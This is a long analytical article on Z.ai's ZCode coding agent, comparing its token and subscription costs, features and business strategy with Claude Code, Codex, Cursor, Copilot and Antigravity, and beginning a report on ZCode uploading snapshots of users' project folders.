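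### A long session on GLM, Claude and GPT

In the hundred-call session, the model reads 10.9 million tokens, of which 208,000 are new and the rest cached. The table compares the cost of this session on GLM-5.2 and on models that people used in Claude Code and Codex in early 2026, assuming the model also writes 100,000 tokens. The price of Claude Opus 4.6 comes from an article on Hugging Face, also titled *GLM-5*, and the prices of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 come from JadeGate (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI charged a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on these models.

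| Model | Price per million tokens (new input, cached, output) | Session with caching | Session without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40, $0.26, $4.40 | $3.51 | $15.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75, $0.175, $14 | $3.64 | $20.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3, $0.30, $15 | $5.33 | $34.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5, $0.50, $25 | $8.89 | $57.00 |

GLM-5.2 costs 28 per cent as much as Opus without caching and 39 per cent as much with it. With caching, it is only 13 cents cheaper than GPT-5.2. Caching narrows the gap because cached text makes up most of a long session, and Z.ai discounts it less steeply than its rivals do. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026) reported in April that Z.ai's price for cached tokens was close to Sonnet 4.6's.

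Anthropic and OpenAI have released several generations of models since the three rivals in the table, and the newer models' prices may differ. The table is therefore a better guide to how caching affects the comparison than to the price gap in December. It also leaves out Anthropic's extra charge for storing text in the cache, which would add about 26 cents to the Opus session.

Z.ai's model is sometimes cheaper from other companies. On December 3, PrimeIntellect, which rents out computing power, offered GLM-5.4 at $1.20 for input, $0.10 for cached input and $4.00 for output. The same session would cost $1.72 there, about half what Z.ai charges.

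### When the subscription is cheaper

On GLM-5.3, the hundred-call session uses about 2,200 credits during peak hours and 1,100 at other times. The next table shows each plan's list price divided by the number of such sessions the plan allows, which is the lowest cost per session a subscriber could reach.

| Tier | Sessions per week, peak | Sessions per week, off-peak | Lowest cost per session, peak | Lowest cost per session, off-peak |
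|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4.5 | 9 | $0.91 | $0.46 |
| Pro | 27 | 54 | $0.61 | $0.30 |
| Max | 64 | 127 | $0.58 | $0.29 |

At peak hours, a Lite subscriber would hit the five-hour limit of 2,000 credits shortly before the end of a session, but the same session would stay well under the limit off-peak.

Z.ai claims that subscribers can save up to 92 per cent compared with API prices. This is correct for a Max subscriber who uses every credit outside peak hours, for whom a long session costs $0.29 instead of $3.51. But that would take 127 long sessions a week, which few people will run. Lite becomes cheaper than paying by the token from the sixth session in a month, and Pro from the twenty-first, so occasional users would do better to pay by the token.

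New subscribers appear to get much less for their money than those who joined before July 30. Z.ai estimated that the old plan's monthly quota was worth 15 to 30 times the fee at API prices. By the calculation above, the new quota is worth about 4 to 12 times. The size of the cut is uncertain because Z.ai doesn't say what mix of tokens it assumed for the old estimate, but even the top of the new range is below the bottom of the old one. Z.ai presented the change as a way to make usage clearer, and it did, but it also seems to have been a large price rise for heavy users.

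### Off-peak tasks

ZCode's August upgrade added idle-time tasks, which presumably let users leave work to run in the cheaper hours. Developers in Singapore or Beijing can easily save this way, because a job that starts at 18:00 uses half the credits of one that runs from 14:00 to 18:00.

In winter, the peak runs from 07:00 to 11:00 in Berlin, from 01:00 to 05:00 in New York, and from 22:00 to 02:00 in San Francisco. American developers therefore pay the low rate during the day, but a task left to run overnight can run into peak hours. In San Francisco, a long job is cheaper if it starts after lunch rather than at bedtime.

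The discount applies only to subscription credits. Z.ai's published API rates don't vary with the hour.

### Retries, waiting and review

A low price per token can still lead to an expensive result, first because users also pay for failed attempts. The Decoder mentions a comparison by the data company Snowflake in which GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 were nearly tied on 103 tasks after three attempts. That is a good result for GLM-5.2, but it doesn't mean the models were equal after one attempt.

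They also have to check the results, and a person's time usually costs more than the tokens. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost of one acceptable result is

(model cost per attempt + review cost per attempt) / success rate.

Suppose that a developer who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each attempt, and that GLM-5.2 succeeds half the time and Opus 4.8 70 per cent of the time. These success rates are illustrative, but Opus 4.8 led by at least this much on some of the hardest tests when GLM-5.2 launched.

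| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per attempt | $3.51 | $8.89 |
| Review cost per attempt | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Assumed success rate | 50% | 70% |
| Average number of attempts | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Cost per acceptable result | $27.02 | $26.99 |

A 61 per cent saving on tokens has disappeared. If both models succeeded equally often, GLM-5.2 would be only 28 per cent cheaper. The saving is largest when an automatic test can reject bad attempts before a person looks at them.

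GLM-5.2 saves $5.38 per session against Opus, which is worth less than six minutes of this developer's time. Early users found the model noticeably slower, so the saving could easily vanish in a session that a person supervises throughout, though the delay wouldn't matter in a job that runs overnight. Outages have a similar effect. *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* recorded only 88 per cent uptime for Z.ai's own GLM-5.4 service on December 3, but that was the day after the API opened, so the figure may not last.

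An agent that gets stuck can also cost far more than planned. The July user who used about 55 million tokens on one task would have paid roughly $18 at API prices, assuming the same mix of tokens as in the long session.

### Is it "a fraction of the cost"?

Subscription prices alone don't support the claim in The Decoder's launch headline that ZCode challenges Claude Code and Codex "at a fraction of the cost".

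| Product | Cheapest paid plan per month | Larger individual plans | Date of the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCode with the GLM Coding Plan | $18 | $72 and $160 | July to autumn 2026 |
| Claude Code | $20 | $100 and $200 | Spring 2026 |
| Codex, through ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Not compared | June 2026 |
| Cursor | $20 | $200 | October 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | $10 | Not compared | June 2026 |
| Antigravity | Free preview at launch | Not compared | November 2025 |

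ZCode's cheapest plan costs $2 less than the cheapest plans for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and $8 more than Copilot's. HyScaler says ZCode's Pro and Max plans have higher list prices than Claude Code and Cursor, but that depends on which tiers are compared. Max costs $40 less than the top plan of either rival. Some of these prices are many months old, and Antigravity's is the oldest.

The amount of work each subscription allows matters more, but the evidence on it is poor. Z.ai publishes its credit formula, so its allowance is fairly easy to calculate. Claude Code and Codex have no equally precise figure. Comparing a fully used GLM subscription with the API price of Opus would be unfair, because a Claude subscription may also include far more use than its fee would buy by the token.

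User complaints suggest that Z.ai's allowance is generous compared with those of Cursor and Copilot. In TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), a Cursor subscriber on the $200 plan reports that one small task with Claude Opus 5.5 used about 21 per cent of a month's quota. A Copilot subscriber used up a month's allowance with two requests to another Claude model. A Z.ai customer on the Max plan complained after a billion tokens had used half of the weekly allowance. At API prices and with the long session's token mix, a billion tokens would cost about $320, twice the monthly fee. These are anecdotes from annoyed customers, and the first two involve expensive Claude models.

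The claim is therefore fair for someone who would otherwise pay by the token for an Opus model, and for a heavy subscriber who works mostly off-peak. It was wrong in comparison with GPT-5.2 in a long, well-cached session, where the two models cost almost the same. A developer who rarely reaches the limits of a $20 subscription would save about $2 a month by switching to ZCode.

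## How does ZCode differ from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Copilot and Antigravity?

ZCode and its five rivals all include a coding agent and do much the same work. Techzine's *Z.ai takes on Cursor and Claude Code with free ZCode* described the products in July 2026 as similar in many ways. They differ more in where the user sees the code, where the agent runs and which models it can call.

| Product | Centred on | Where the agent runs | Parallel agents | Phone control | Models | Source code |
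|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCode | Agent window | User's computer, or a remote machine through SSH | Yes | Remote Control, WeChat, Feishu | GLM, others with a key | Public |
| Claude Code | Terminal | User's computer or Anthropic's cloud | Yes | Remote Control | Claude | Private |
| Codex | Terminal, desktop app and ChatGPT | User's computer or OpenAI's cloud | Yes | ChatGPT app | OpenAI's | Command-line program public |
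| Cursor | Code editor | User's computer or Cursor's cloud | Yes | Web app | Several companies' | Private |
| GitHub Copilot | Code editor and GitHub | User's computer or GitHub's cloud | Yes | GitHub app | Several companies' | VS Code chat extension public |
| Antigravity | Code editor and agent manager | User's computer | Yes | Unclear | Gemini, some Claude and OpenAI models | Private |

The Antigravity row describes the product Google launched in November 2025, so it may be out of date. Cursor and Copilot also change quickly, and their cloud and phone features date from 2025.

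The "centred on" column shows only each product's emphasis. Claude Code can be used in a terminal, code editors, a desktop app and the browser, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*. All five rivals have command-line versions, and the project page of jcode, another coding agent, compares their memory use. According to Amplifying's profile, ZCode also has a command-line version, which runs without opening the ZCode window.

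### No traditional code editor

ZCode has no traditional code editor, as Copes points out. Cursor is a modified copy of VS Code, so its users can change a button's label by typing in the file, while ZCode users have to ask the agent or open the file in another program. Since version 3.18.2, users can edit and save local web pages in ZCode's built-in browser, but this doesn't help with other kinds of code.

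The difference matters most to people who still write much of their code by hand. Copes thinks ZCode suits those who want the agent to write while they review. But an editor also helps with reviewing, because a developer can jump from a changed function to every place that uses it. ZCode users can keep VS Code open on the same folder, and many probably do.

Cursor also has more extensions than ZCode has plugins, according to Dragos, and this could decide the choice for someone who relies on a particular debugger.

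Antigravity launched with a code editor and a separate window for managing several agents. Copilot adds an agent to editors that people already use and to GitHub, where a developer can assign it a bug report and get a pull request back. eesel's *The 8 best ZCode alternatives in 2026* (2026) recommends Copilot for teams that do most of their work in GitHub, Cursor for people who want an editor built around AI, and Claude Code for autonomous work in the terminal. eesel sells AI agents itself, but these recommendations fit how the products work.

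### Local and cloud agents

ZCode's agent normally works on the user's computer, so it can use whatever is already there, such as a test database or uncommitted changes. The computer has to stay on, even when the user is giving instructions from a phone.

A cloud agent runs on the provider's machine, using a copy of the repository. The developer can close the laptop while it works, and a bad command can't delete local files. But the cloud machine needs its own copy of everything the project depends on, and it usually can't reach a database on the developer's computer. eesel picks Codex for running several cloud tasks in parallel, which would suit a team with twenty small, independent bugs to fix.

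Amplifying lists a "remote/cloud workspace" among ZCode's features. This probably refers to projects on remote machines, which users have to supply. Someone who already rents a server can get most of the benefits of a cloud agent this way, since ZCode's remote sessions now continue when their own computer disconnects. For anyone else, Codex or the browser version of Claude Code is simpler.

All six products offer parallel work, so it isn't a good reason to choose one over another. MCP Directory reported in July that Claude Code's subagents could start their own subagents, several levels deep. This might be a reason to choose Claude Code for very large jobs, but few people are likely to need it.

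### WeChat and Feishu

Phone control isn't unique to ZCode either, although Dragos's comparison table lists it as missing from Claude Code. Anthropic introduced Remote Control for Claude Code on February 25, 2026, four months before ZCode's international launch, and it also connects the phone through a QR code. The table also wrongly lists conversation checkpoints as missing from Cursor and Claude Code, which both had them by the end of 2025.

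Developers can control ZCode through WeChat and Feishu, which does set it apart. Techzine expects this to appeal especially to Chinese developers, who use these apps for much of their work communication. According to MCP Directory, Claude Code's chat connections are mainly with Telegram and Discord. A team in Shanghai that discusses its bugs in a Feishu group can give ZCode a task in the same conversation. The team may also have trouble getting access to the American products. A developer who doesn't use WeChat or Feishu would use Remote Control instead. Z.ai has promised support for Discord and for two more Chinese workplace apps, DingTalk and WeCom, but hadn't released it by early November.

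### Bring your own key

Z.ai tunes ZCode's agent to its own GLM models. Anthropic and OpenAI also build Claude Code and Codex around their own models, while Cursor, Copilot and Antigravity offer models from several companies. ZCode is unusual in officially supporting many other model families despite being tuned for one.

ZCode supports the others through "bring your own key." An API key is a secret code that a model provider uses to identify and bill a customer. The user enters the key in ZCode's settings, along with the provider's web address and a model name if ZCode doesn't already have them. ZCode's agent still carries out the task, but the harness sends the conversation to that provider instead of Z.ai.

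Dragos lists settings for Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi's MiMo models, and for OpenRouter, which gives access to more than 100 models with one key. Other providers work if they accept requests in OpenAI's or Anthropic's format. The model can also run on the user's own computer, if the computer is powerful enough. Dragos and Copes both report that users can start with another company's key, so Amplifying's description of ZCode as tied to a Z.ai account seems too strong.

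In July, MCP Directory called mixing providers ZCode's "real differentiator". One subagent can use GLM while others use Claude and DeepSeek on the same task. A developer could have GLM write the code cheaply and a Claude model review it. Claude would be less likely to repeat GLM's misunderstandings than GLM would be when checking its own work in Goal mode. However, the user has to manage several bills, and each provider receives the part of the project its model reads.

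Bring your own key also has some limits that are easy to miss:

- **Subscriptions.** Z.ai's launch post promised that the feature "works with your existing subscriptions and APIs". But Claude Pro and Max subscriptions are separate from Anthropic's API, according to Zed's *Use API Access*, a manual page for the code editor Zed. A Claude subscriber who wants to use Claude in ZCode therefore has to pay again, by the token. Three long sessions on Claude Opus 4.6, at about $9 each, would cost more than a month of the $20 subscription. The promise holds better for plans that come with a key, such as OpenCode Go.
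- **Tuning.** Z.ai designs the harness for GLM, and other models may not work as well in it. Version 3.18.2 fixed a fault in which some models' built-in tools produced abnormal replies.
- **Z.ai's own services.** Some of the extra tools, such as image analysis, need a separate key from Z.ai even when another company's model runs the agent.
- **Existing settings.** ZCode doesn't pick up keys that a developer has stored in the terminal's settings, so the user has to enter them again.

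Since October 16, 2026, Z.ai has managed Coding Plan keys separately from ordinary API keys. A subscriber who enters an ordinary key in ZCode pays by the token instead of using the subscription, and changing the web address doesn't fix this. Dragos advises checking the Usage Stats page after setup. If it shows per-token charges instead of plan credits, the key is the wrong kind.

### Models and agents from other companies

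Using a Claude model in ZCode isn't the same as using Claude Code, because the model still runs in Z.ai's harness. Zed's *AI Quick Start* says a complete agent usually brings its own login, subscription, model settings, tools and MCP connections.

According to AI Insight Log, the December 2025 version of Z Code ran complete agents from other companies and let users switch between them with one API key. Z.ai moved away from this in version 3.0, and Copes reports that by September ZCode could run parallel tasks only with its own agent.

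This loss matters to people who pay for several agents and want to manage them in one place. For them, Zed is now closer to the original Z Code than ZCode is. Zed connects to outside agents through a shared standard, and its *Agent Client Protocol* lists Claude Agent, Codex CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google Antigravity among the agents that support it. Someone who only wants to try a different model on a task can stay in ZCode and enter an API key.

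### GLM in Claude Code and other tools

A GLM Coding Plan works in more than 20 coding tools, including Claude Code. Z.ai's servers accept requests in Anthropic's format, so Claude Code can use them without any change to the program.

To use GLM models in Claude Code, the user enters Z.ai's web address and a Coding Plan key. Copes adds three more settings to choose the models. Claude Code normally divides its work among Anthropic's large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Copes replaces Opus and Sonnet with GLM-5.3, and Haiku with GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai also provides a helper program that does the setup.

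Afterwards, the `/status` command in Claude Code shows which address and model are in use. The wrong address can produce an "Insufficient Balance" error even when the subscription is active, presumably because the request goes to the customer's pay-as-you-go account, which may be empty.

Some tools that accept a Z.ai key don't use the plan. In Kilo, another coding agent, usage with an ordinary Z.ai key is billed by the token. Codex can also run GLM models, and Dragos lists a separate Z.ai address for it.

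For someone who has spent months writing hooks and scripts for Claude Code, running GLM there is probably a better way to try it than moving to ZCode. It also lets a developer compare the two harnesses using the same model and project, though a small difference won't show up in a few tasks. Prompts and code still go to Z.ai's servers, so this doesn't help a company that can't send its code there. It does avoid anything the ZCode application does in the background.

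Subscribers now have less financial reason to use their plan inside ZCode. At launch, they got 50 per cent more usage there than in other tools, but in November Dragos could no longer find this benefit in Z.ai's documentation. ZCode also has idle-time tasks, which run free when Z.ai has spare capacity and don't use the plan's quota. Z.ai was still extending these to subscribers in November. They suit work with no deadline, such as a weekly search for broken links.

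### Owners and source code

Cursor was an independent company that built an editor for other companies' models. In July, Techzine reported that SpaceX had recently acquired it for $60 billion. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, so it has a reason to favour them in Cursor. There is no sign yet that it has shut out competitors' models, and Cursor subscribers have since reported using Claude Opus 5.5. Customers who chose Cursor for its neutrality should probably still check which models it offers before renewing. Windsurf, another editor based on VS Code, also has a new owner and is now part of Devin, a competing coding agent.

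All six products, including Cursor under SpaceX, belong to companies that develop their own AI models. ZCode users have some protection if Z.ai loses interest in supporting competitors, because the application's source code is public and its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify the program and distribute the result. Z.ai released the code in September, though without its commit history (Stan, 2026, *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*). By mid-November, GitHub users had made 2,695 forks, or copies of the repository under their own accounts, although most forks on GitHub never become separate products.

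ZCode's code is now public, although Amplifying's profile still describes it as proprietary. This is an advantage over Claude Code and Cursor for developers who want to inspect or change their tools. It is less of one over Codex, because OpenAI has published the code of Codex's command-line program since 2025.

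## Why does Z.ai give the app away, and has it won users?

Z.ai earns nothing from ZCode itself, so giving it away makes sense only if enough users go on to buy a GLM Coding Plan subscription or pay for tokens.

Z.ai explained part of this strategy to shareholders in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which describes a business that moved from selling models to selling calls to them, then subscriptions, and eventually "end-to-end task outcomes". The announcement describes ZCode's technical role as a harness, but it doesn't present the free app as a way to sell subscriptions.

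Securities Times' *智谱ZCode用户突破100万 推动复杂任务自主交付* describes Z.ai as combining a model, a harness and a subscription service. i-SCOOP, a business technology site, says ZCode's revenue comes through the Coding Plan. That is almost certainly right, since ZCode has no other obvious source of income.

### What Z.ai gains from owning the application

Before ZCode had its own agent, Z.ai sold GLM to programmers through other companies' tools. But a customer who runs GLM in Claude Code can switch back to a Claude model by changing a few settings. Anthropic also controls Claude Code's updates, and one of them could break the connection to GLM, deliberately or by accident. In ZCode, GLM is the default and Z.ai controls the updates. It is fairly safe to infer that Z.ai gives the app away to keep GLM customers and depend less on other companies' tools.

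Open weights make the application more valuable to Z.ai. The company spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $317 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026. Another company can download GLM-5.2 and sell access to it without paying for any of that work, so it can charge little more than the cost of running the hardware. Z.ai therefore can't rely on the model alone to keep customers. An application gives them other reasons to stay, such as saved settings, a familiar way of working and a subscription that works as soon as they sign in.

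This advantage weakened in September, when Z.ai published ZCode's source code too. A hosting company could now distribute a version of ZCode that uses its own servers by default. Z.ai still decides who gets new models first, and Coding Plan subscribers got GLM-5.4 nine days before it became generally available through the API.

Owning the harness also lets Z.ai reduce its costs through changes it can't make in Claude Code. According to Securities Times, the company said in August that better caching in ZCode made the Coding Plan's allowance go about 30 per cent further. Under the plan's credit formula, raising the share of cached input from 88 to 98 per cent would have this effect, if output is excluded. The saving lets Z.ai serve more people with the same chips.

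The last benefit is information about how people use the model. Z.ai told shareholders that wide distribution through open source is "a prerequisite for the model to receive real-world task feedback". It also said it collects agent trajectories (records of the steps an agent takes on a task) partly "through the developer ecosystem". Z.ai filters these records and uses them in training.

A harness can supply better feedback than an API. Both receive the text of each request, but the harness can also record whether the user kept an edit, undid it or gave up. However, the announcement isn't evidence that Z.ai trains its models on ZCode users' sessions, because it doesn't name ZCode as a source of training data and "developer ecosystem" could mean several things.

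### Restrictions on American tools

ZCode launched internationally when many developers had reason to worry about relying on American models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China. In September 2025, it also barred companies more than half owned by businesses based there, even if they operate elsewhere.

The US government then briefly went much further. On June 12, 2026, it suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to i-SCOOP. It withdrew the order on June 30, the day before ZCode's launch. i-SCOOP also says Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on the day the restriction began. Chinese reports date the release to June 13, which may only reflect the time difference.

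Z.ai had been developing ZCode since at least 2025, so the restriction can't explain why the company built it. The restriction did give Z.ai a good sales argument, because an 18-day interruption would be a serious problem for a team that depended on Fable 5. i-SCOOP argues that companies now have to ask whether a coding tool will stay available, and that a downloadable model addresses this concern.

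The argument is much weaker for ordinary ZCode users, whose requests go to Z.ai's servers. They no longer depend on American policy, but they do depend on a Chinese company that has to follow Chinese law. Only customers that run the model on their own hardware avoid both. Few can afford the hardware for a model with 744 billion parameters, and those that can don't have to pay Z.ai.

Claude Code's hidden tracking of Chinese users also helped Z.ai in the week of the launch. Shen reported on July 2 that Anthropic had responded to the tracking claim and was removing the code. The removal leaves little doubt that the code existed, but it doesn't show what Anthropic used the information for. Anthropic may have wanted to enforce its ban, since programmers in China can try to reach Claude through foreign accounts. Many developers would object to hidden tracking whatever the reason. Z.ai lost much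 of this advantage in September, when ferstar found that ZCode was uploading data in the background.

Price also helped Z.ai. In *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, Chang (2026) described Chinese companies as trying to win users driven away by rising American prices. A month later, 36Kr's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026) noted that Z.ai's overseas subscription prices had come close to Claude Code's. Low prices may have brought people to GLM in the spring, but by the summer they were a much weaker reason to choose a subscription.

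### What "one million users" means

On August 11, 2026, Z.ai announced that ZCode had passed one million users. Neither Securities Times nor Eastmoney's *智谱ZCode用户突破100万，四项新功能上线* (2026) specifies whether the figure counts registered accounts, downloads or active users.

Z.ai's user figure seems most likely to be a count of registrations. Companies with many active users usually advertise that number specifically, and Z.ai's free-token offers rewarded people for opening an account whether or not they came back. If one account in five was active in a given week, ZCode would have had about 200,000 weekly users, which would still be a good result for such a new product. The true share could easily be higher or lower. Public pull requests, at about 150 a week, aren't enough to determine it because most programming happens in private.

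In its 2025 annual results, issued under the listing name Knowledge Atlas, Z.ai reported more than 242,000 paying developers on the Coding Plan. They subscribed before ZCode had its own agent, so most of them were probably using GLM in other tools. Z.ai doesn't appear to have published a newer count. Calls to the model through the Coding Plan grew more than 23-fold between the start of 2026 and the end of August, but a single agent can make hundreds of calls, so the number of subscribers probably grew much less.

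Some larger figures refer to Z.ai's model platform, which sells access to GLM, rather than to ZCode. Z.ai reported 7.4 million at the end of August, and TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) describes that month's total as registered API users. The platform passed 10 million developers on November 17, according to Yicai's *智谱MaaS平台开发者数量突破1000万 GLM开源模型Token调用占比超60%* (2026).

Yicai's report compares this figure with China's roughly 10 million programmers and describes the platform's reach among developers as universal. That doesn't follow, because foreigners can register too, one person can open several accounts, and many accounts may be inactive.

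The platform gained about 800,000 accounts a month in July and August, then about a million a month until mid-November. The uploads don't seem to have slowed registrations, but some people may have stopped using ZCode and kept using GLM. Z.ai doesn't appear to have updated its ZCode user count since August, so the effect on ZCode itself is unknown.

### How much money coding brings in

Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan (about $142 million), almost five times as much as a year earlier. Its "open platform and API" business brought in 825 million yuan, or 86.5 per cent of the total. That category includes services such as coding as well as ordinary API sales, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*.

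Z.ai calls coding its "primary revenue source", but the interim results announcement doesn't give a separate figure for coding or the Coding Plan. Coding is presumably the largest part of the 86.5 per cent. A rough calculation suggests that subscriptions didn't make up most of the platform's revenue. If 242,000 people had each paid $18 a month for six months, they would have brought in about $26 million, roughly a fifth of that revenue. The real figure could be quite different, because many early subscribers paid less than $18, others had more expensive plans, and the number of subscribers changed.

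ZCode can't have contributed much to these results, because Z.ai released version 3.0 in mid-June and launched the application internationally the day after the half-year ended.

Sales then rose quickly. 36Kr reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, 15 times its level in January. Z.ai didn't respond to 36Kr's questions. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) put the figure at $1.6 billion for August. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year, so $1.6 billion means about $133 million a month, nearly as much as Z.ai earned in the first half of the year.

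The 15-fold rise in monthly sales that 36Kr reported fits Z.ai's earlier results fairly well. If sales grew by the same percentage each month, from $5.6 million in January to $83 million in July, they would total about $136 million from January to June. Z.ai reported about $123 million from its platform in that period.

Annualised revenue is a weak guide to what Z.ai will earn in a year, since subscribers can cancel and API customers can switch providers. Some of the growth came from higher prices. Z.ai's average API price roughly doubled between the start of the year and the end of August, and on July 30 the company cut the usage new subscribers got for their money.

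In September, Z.ai raised its target for annualised revenue at the end of 2026 from $2.4 billion to $3 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). Sales must grow about 17 per cent a month from August's level to reach that target, compared with about 57 per cent a month between January and July. The target therefore looks attainable, but Z.ai doesn't appear to have published a newer figure showing whether it is on track to meet it. For comparison, i-SCOOP puts Claude Code alone at about $2.5 billion in early 2026 and Cursor at about $2 billion.

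### Limited computing capacity

A free app can attract more use than a company's computers can handle, and Z.ai was short of computing capacity even before ZCode had its own agent. After Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, demand soon used up nearly all its capacity. The company temporarily stopped selling the Coding Plan, which Yicai Global calls its main product.

Z.ai had already tried to limit demand through prices. On February 12, it raised the plan's price by at least 30 per cent for new subscribers because of a rapid increase in users, according to *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, 2026). On February 21, it apologised for the GLM-5 rollout after users complained about billing, throttling (deliberately slowed or limited service) and faults in how Z.ai moved them to the new model, according to *Z.ai apology over GLM-5 rollout highlights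 operational risks for AI firms* (Hsiao).

Z.ai has since added a lot of hardware. TechNode reported in August that the company was adding more than 50,000 Chinese-made AI chips, and the interim results describe a cluster of over 100,000. In mid-September, management told investors that computing capacity was no longer a major constraint on short-term revenue growth. The company had just sold about $5 billion of shares and bonds, so management had an incentive to sound confident. But Z.ai was giving subscribers unlimited overnight use of GLM-5.3-Flash at the time, which it could hardly have done during a severe shortage.

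Z.ai probably still runs short of computing power at certain hours, since it charges more credits at peak times and runs free tasks only when it has capacity to spare. It has also agreed to share revenue with cloud companies that run GLM on their own machines. This reduces the load on Z.ai's servers, but customers then deal with the cloud company instead of Z.ai.

### Who pays for the cheap use

In the first half of 2026, Z.ai's cloud services overall earned more than they directly cost to provide. Their gross margin was 24.6 per cent, up from slightly below zero a year earlier.

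Z.ai probably loses money on its heaviest subscribers. Someone who uses every credit of a Max plan outside peak hours pays about 8 per cent of the API price, so Z.ai would break even only if running the model cost no more than that. But direct costs took about 75 per cent of the cloud business's revenue in the first half.

The analysts cited by Ma compare the Coding Plan to a mobile phone plan, and it probably makes money in much the same way, because most people don't use everything they pay for. Goal mode could make the plan less profitable, since subscribers can easily use up their allowance while they sleep.

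Z.ai says its cost per token has fallen 80 per cent since the start of the year. If that saving and the doubling of API prices had applied to all its traffic, direct costs would have fallen from about 81 per cent of cloud revenue to about 8 per cent, and even the heaviest Max subscriber's fee might roughly cover the cost of serving them. The actual margin for the first half was far lower than this implies, so either most of the improvement came late or it applied to only some models.

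Z.ai's launch offer of 25 million free tokens looks like a fairly inexpensive way to find customers. Using them in long, well-cached sessions would cost about $8 at API prices, or $8 million if a million new users had each claimed the full amount. Many probably used far less. By comparison, Z.ai spent 178 million yuan, about $26 million, on sales and marketing in the first half.

Developing the models costs much more. Li (2026) calculates in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* that research and development spending was about 2.2 times revenue in the first half of the year. Z.ai lost 2.07 billion yuan in that period and had about 4 billion yuan in cash at the end of June, enough for roughly another year of similar losses. It then raised about $9 billion in less than three months.

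| Completed in 2026 | What Z.ai sold | Amount raised | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | New shares | HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) | HK$1,588 |
| September 16 | New shares | HK$15.7 billion ($2 billion) | HK$714 |
| September 18 | Convertible bonds due in 2027 | 20.1 billion yuan ($3 billion) | HK$892.50 if converted |

The law firm Linklaters (2026), which advised on the July sale, called it by far the year's largest technology share sale of its kind in Asia. Caixin's *智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资* (2026) reported that the September shares sold for almost 10 per cent below the market price, and they cost 55 per cent less than the July shares. By September 17, Z.ai's shares had fallen about 75 per cent from their June peak but were still worth more than six times their January listing price.

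The bonds pay no interest, and holders can convert them into shares at HK$892.50 each. Yicai's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026) reported that Z.ai completed the bond sale on September 18, the same day ferstar published the findings about ZCode's uploads. The shares had closed at HK$740 the day before. Unless the shares rise about a fifth from that price, holders have little reason to convert, and Z.ai will have to repay about $3 billion in 2027.

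TMTPost's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* argues that investors should ask how much an AI company has to spend to sustain its annualised revenue. The question is especially relevant to Z.ai because its customers can move to another open-weight model within minutes if it stops improving GLM. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the day before 36Kr published its article about Z.ai's $1 billion.

### Z.ai hasn't tried very hard to lock users in

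Z.ai's main aim does not seem to be keeping programmers inside ZCode. On November 23, it released GLM-5.4 simultaneously in ZCode and in competing tools, including ByteDance's Trae and Alibaba's Qoder, 第一财经 reported. ZCode also accepts other companies' models, and the Coding Plan works in more than 20 tools. Since September 2, Z.ai has also sold the plan in a shop on Tmall, Alibaba's consumer marketplace.

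Z.ai therefore seems to care more about selling GLM than about where people use it. ZCode is one way to reach customers, and it protects Z.ai if a competitor closes its tool to outside models. Strong demand for GLM is also poor evidence of demand for ZCode. On the data platform Databricks, GLM models accounted for more than 60 per cent of the tokens used with open-weight models as of November 2, according to Yicai, but those customers can use GLM without installing ZCode.

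## What did ZCode upload from users' computers?

ZCode packed users' project folders, including their Git history, into encrypted archives in the background and uploaded at least some of them to cloud storage. The developer ferstar made this public on September 18, 2026. The archives, called repository snapshots, contained far more than the files the model needed for a task. The best-known one, a 313 MB archive of a commercial project, never reached the server, although some reports say it did.

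### The archive on ferstar's laptop

ferstar was a paying customer who had recommended ZCode to other developers the evening before, according to 虎嗅网's *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026). He was short of space on a MacBook Air with a 256 GB disk, and noticed that ZCode's data folder, `~/.zcode`, took up more than 700 MB. Session databases, logs and supporting software accounted for a little over half. Most of the rest was a single encrypted file in a subfolder named checkpoints.

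A status file beside it gave the path of one of ferstar's commercial projects and labelled the archive "baseline", meaning a full snapshot. It also recorded 564 failed uploads. The archive was in a folder named "pending", waiting for the next attempt. ferstar deleted the archive, but within about half an hour ZCode had built a new one and the count of failed uploads had risen to 565.

The logs didn't show where the archive was supposed to go, so ferstar unpacked app.asar, the file that holds the application's code, and traced the upload process there. He also found that the application kept connections open to Z.ai and to two Alibaba storage servers. These connections are consistent with the code, but they don't show what the application was sending.

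### How ZCode made and sent a snapshot

The process had six steps:

1. **Trigger.** The snapshot component started with the application and needed only a valid login. It took a snapshot before every prompt and when a task finished.
2. **Request.** ZCode asked Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server replied with an identifier for the snapshot, a size limit, temporary credentials for Alibaba's storage service and a public encryption key.
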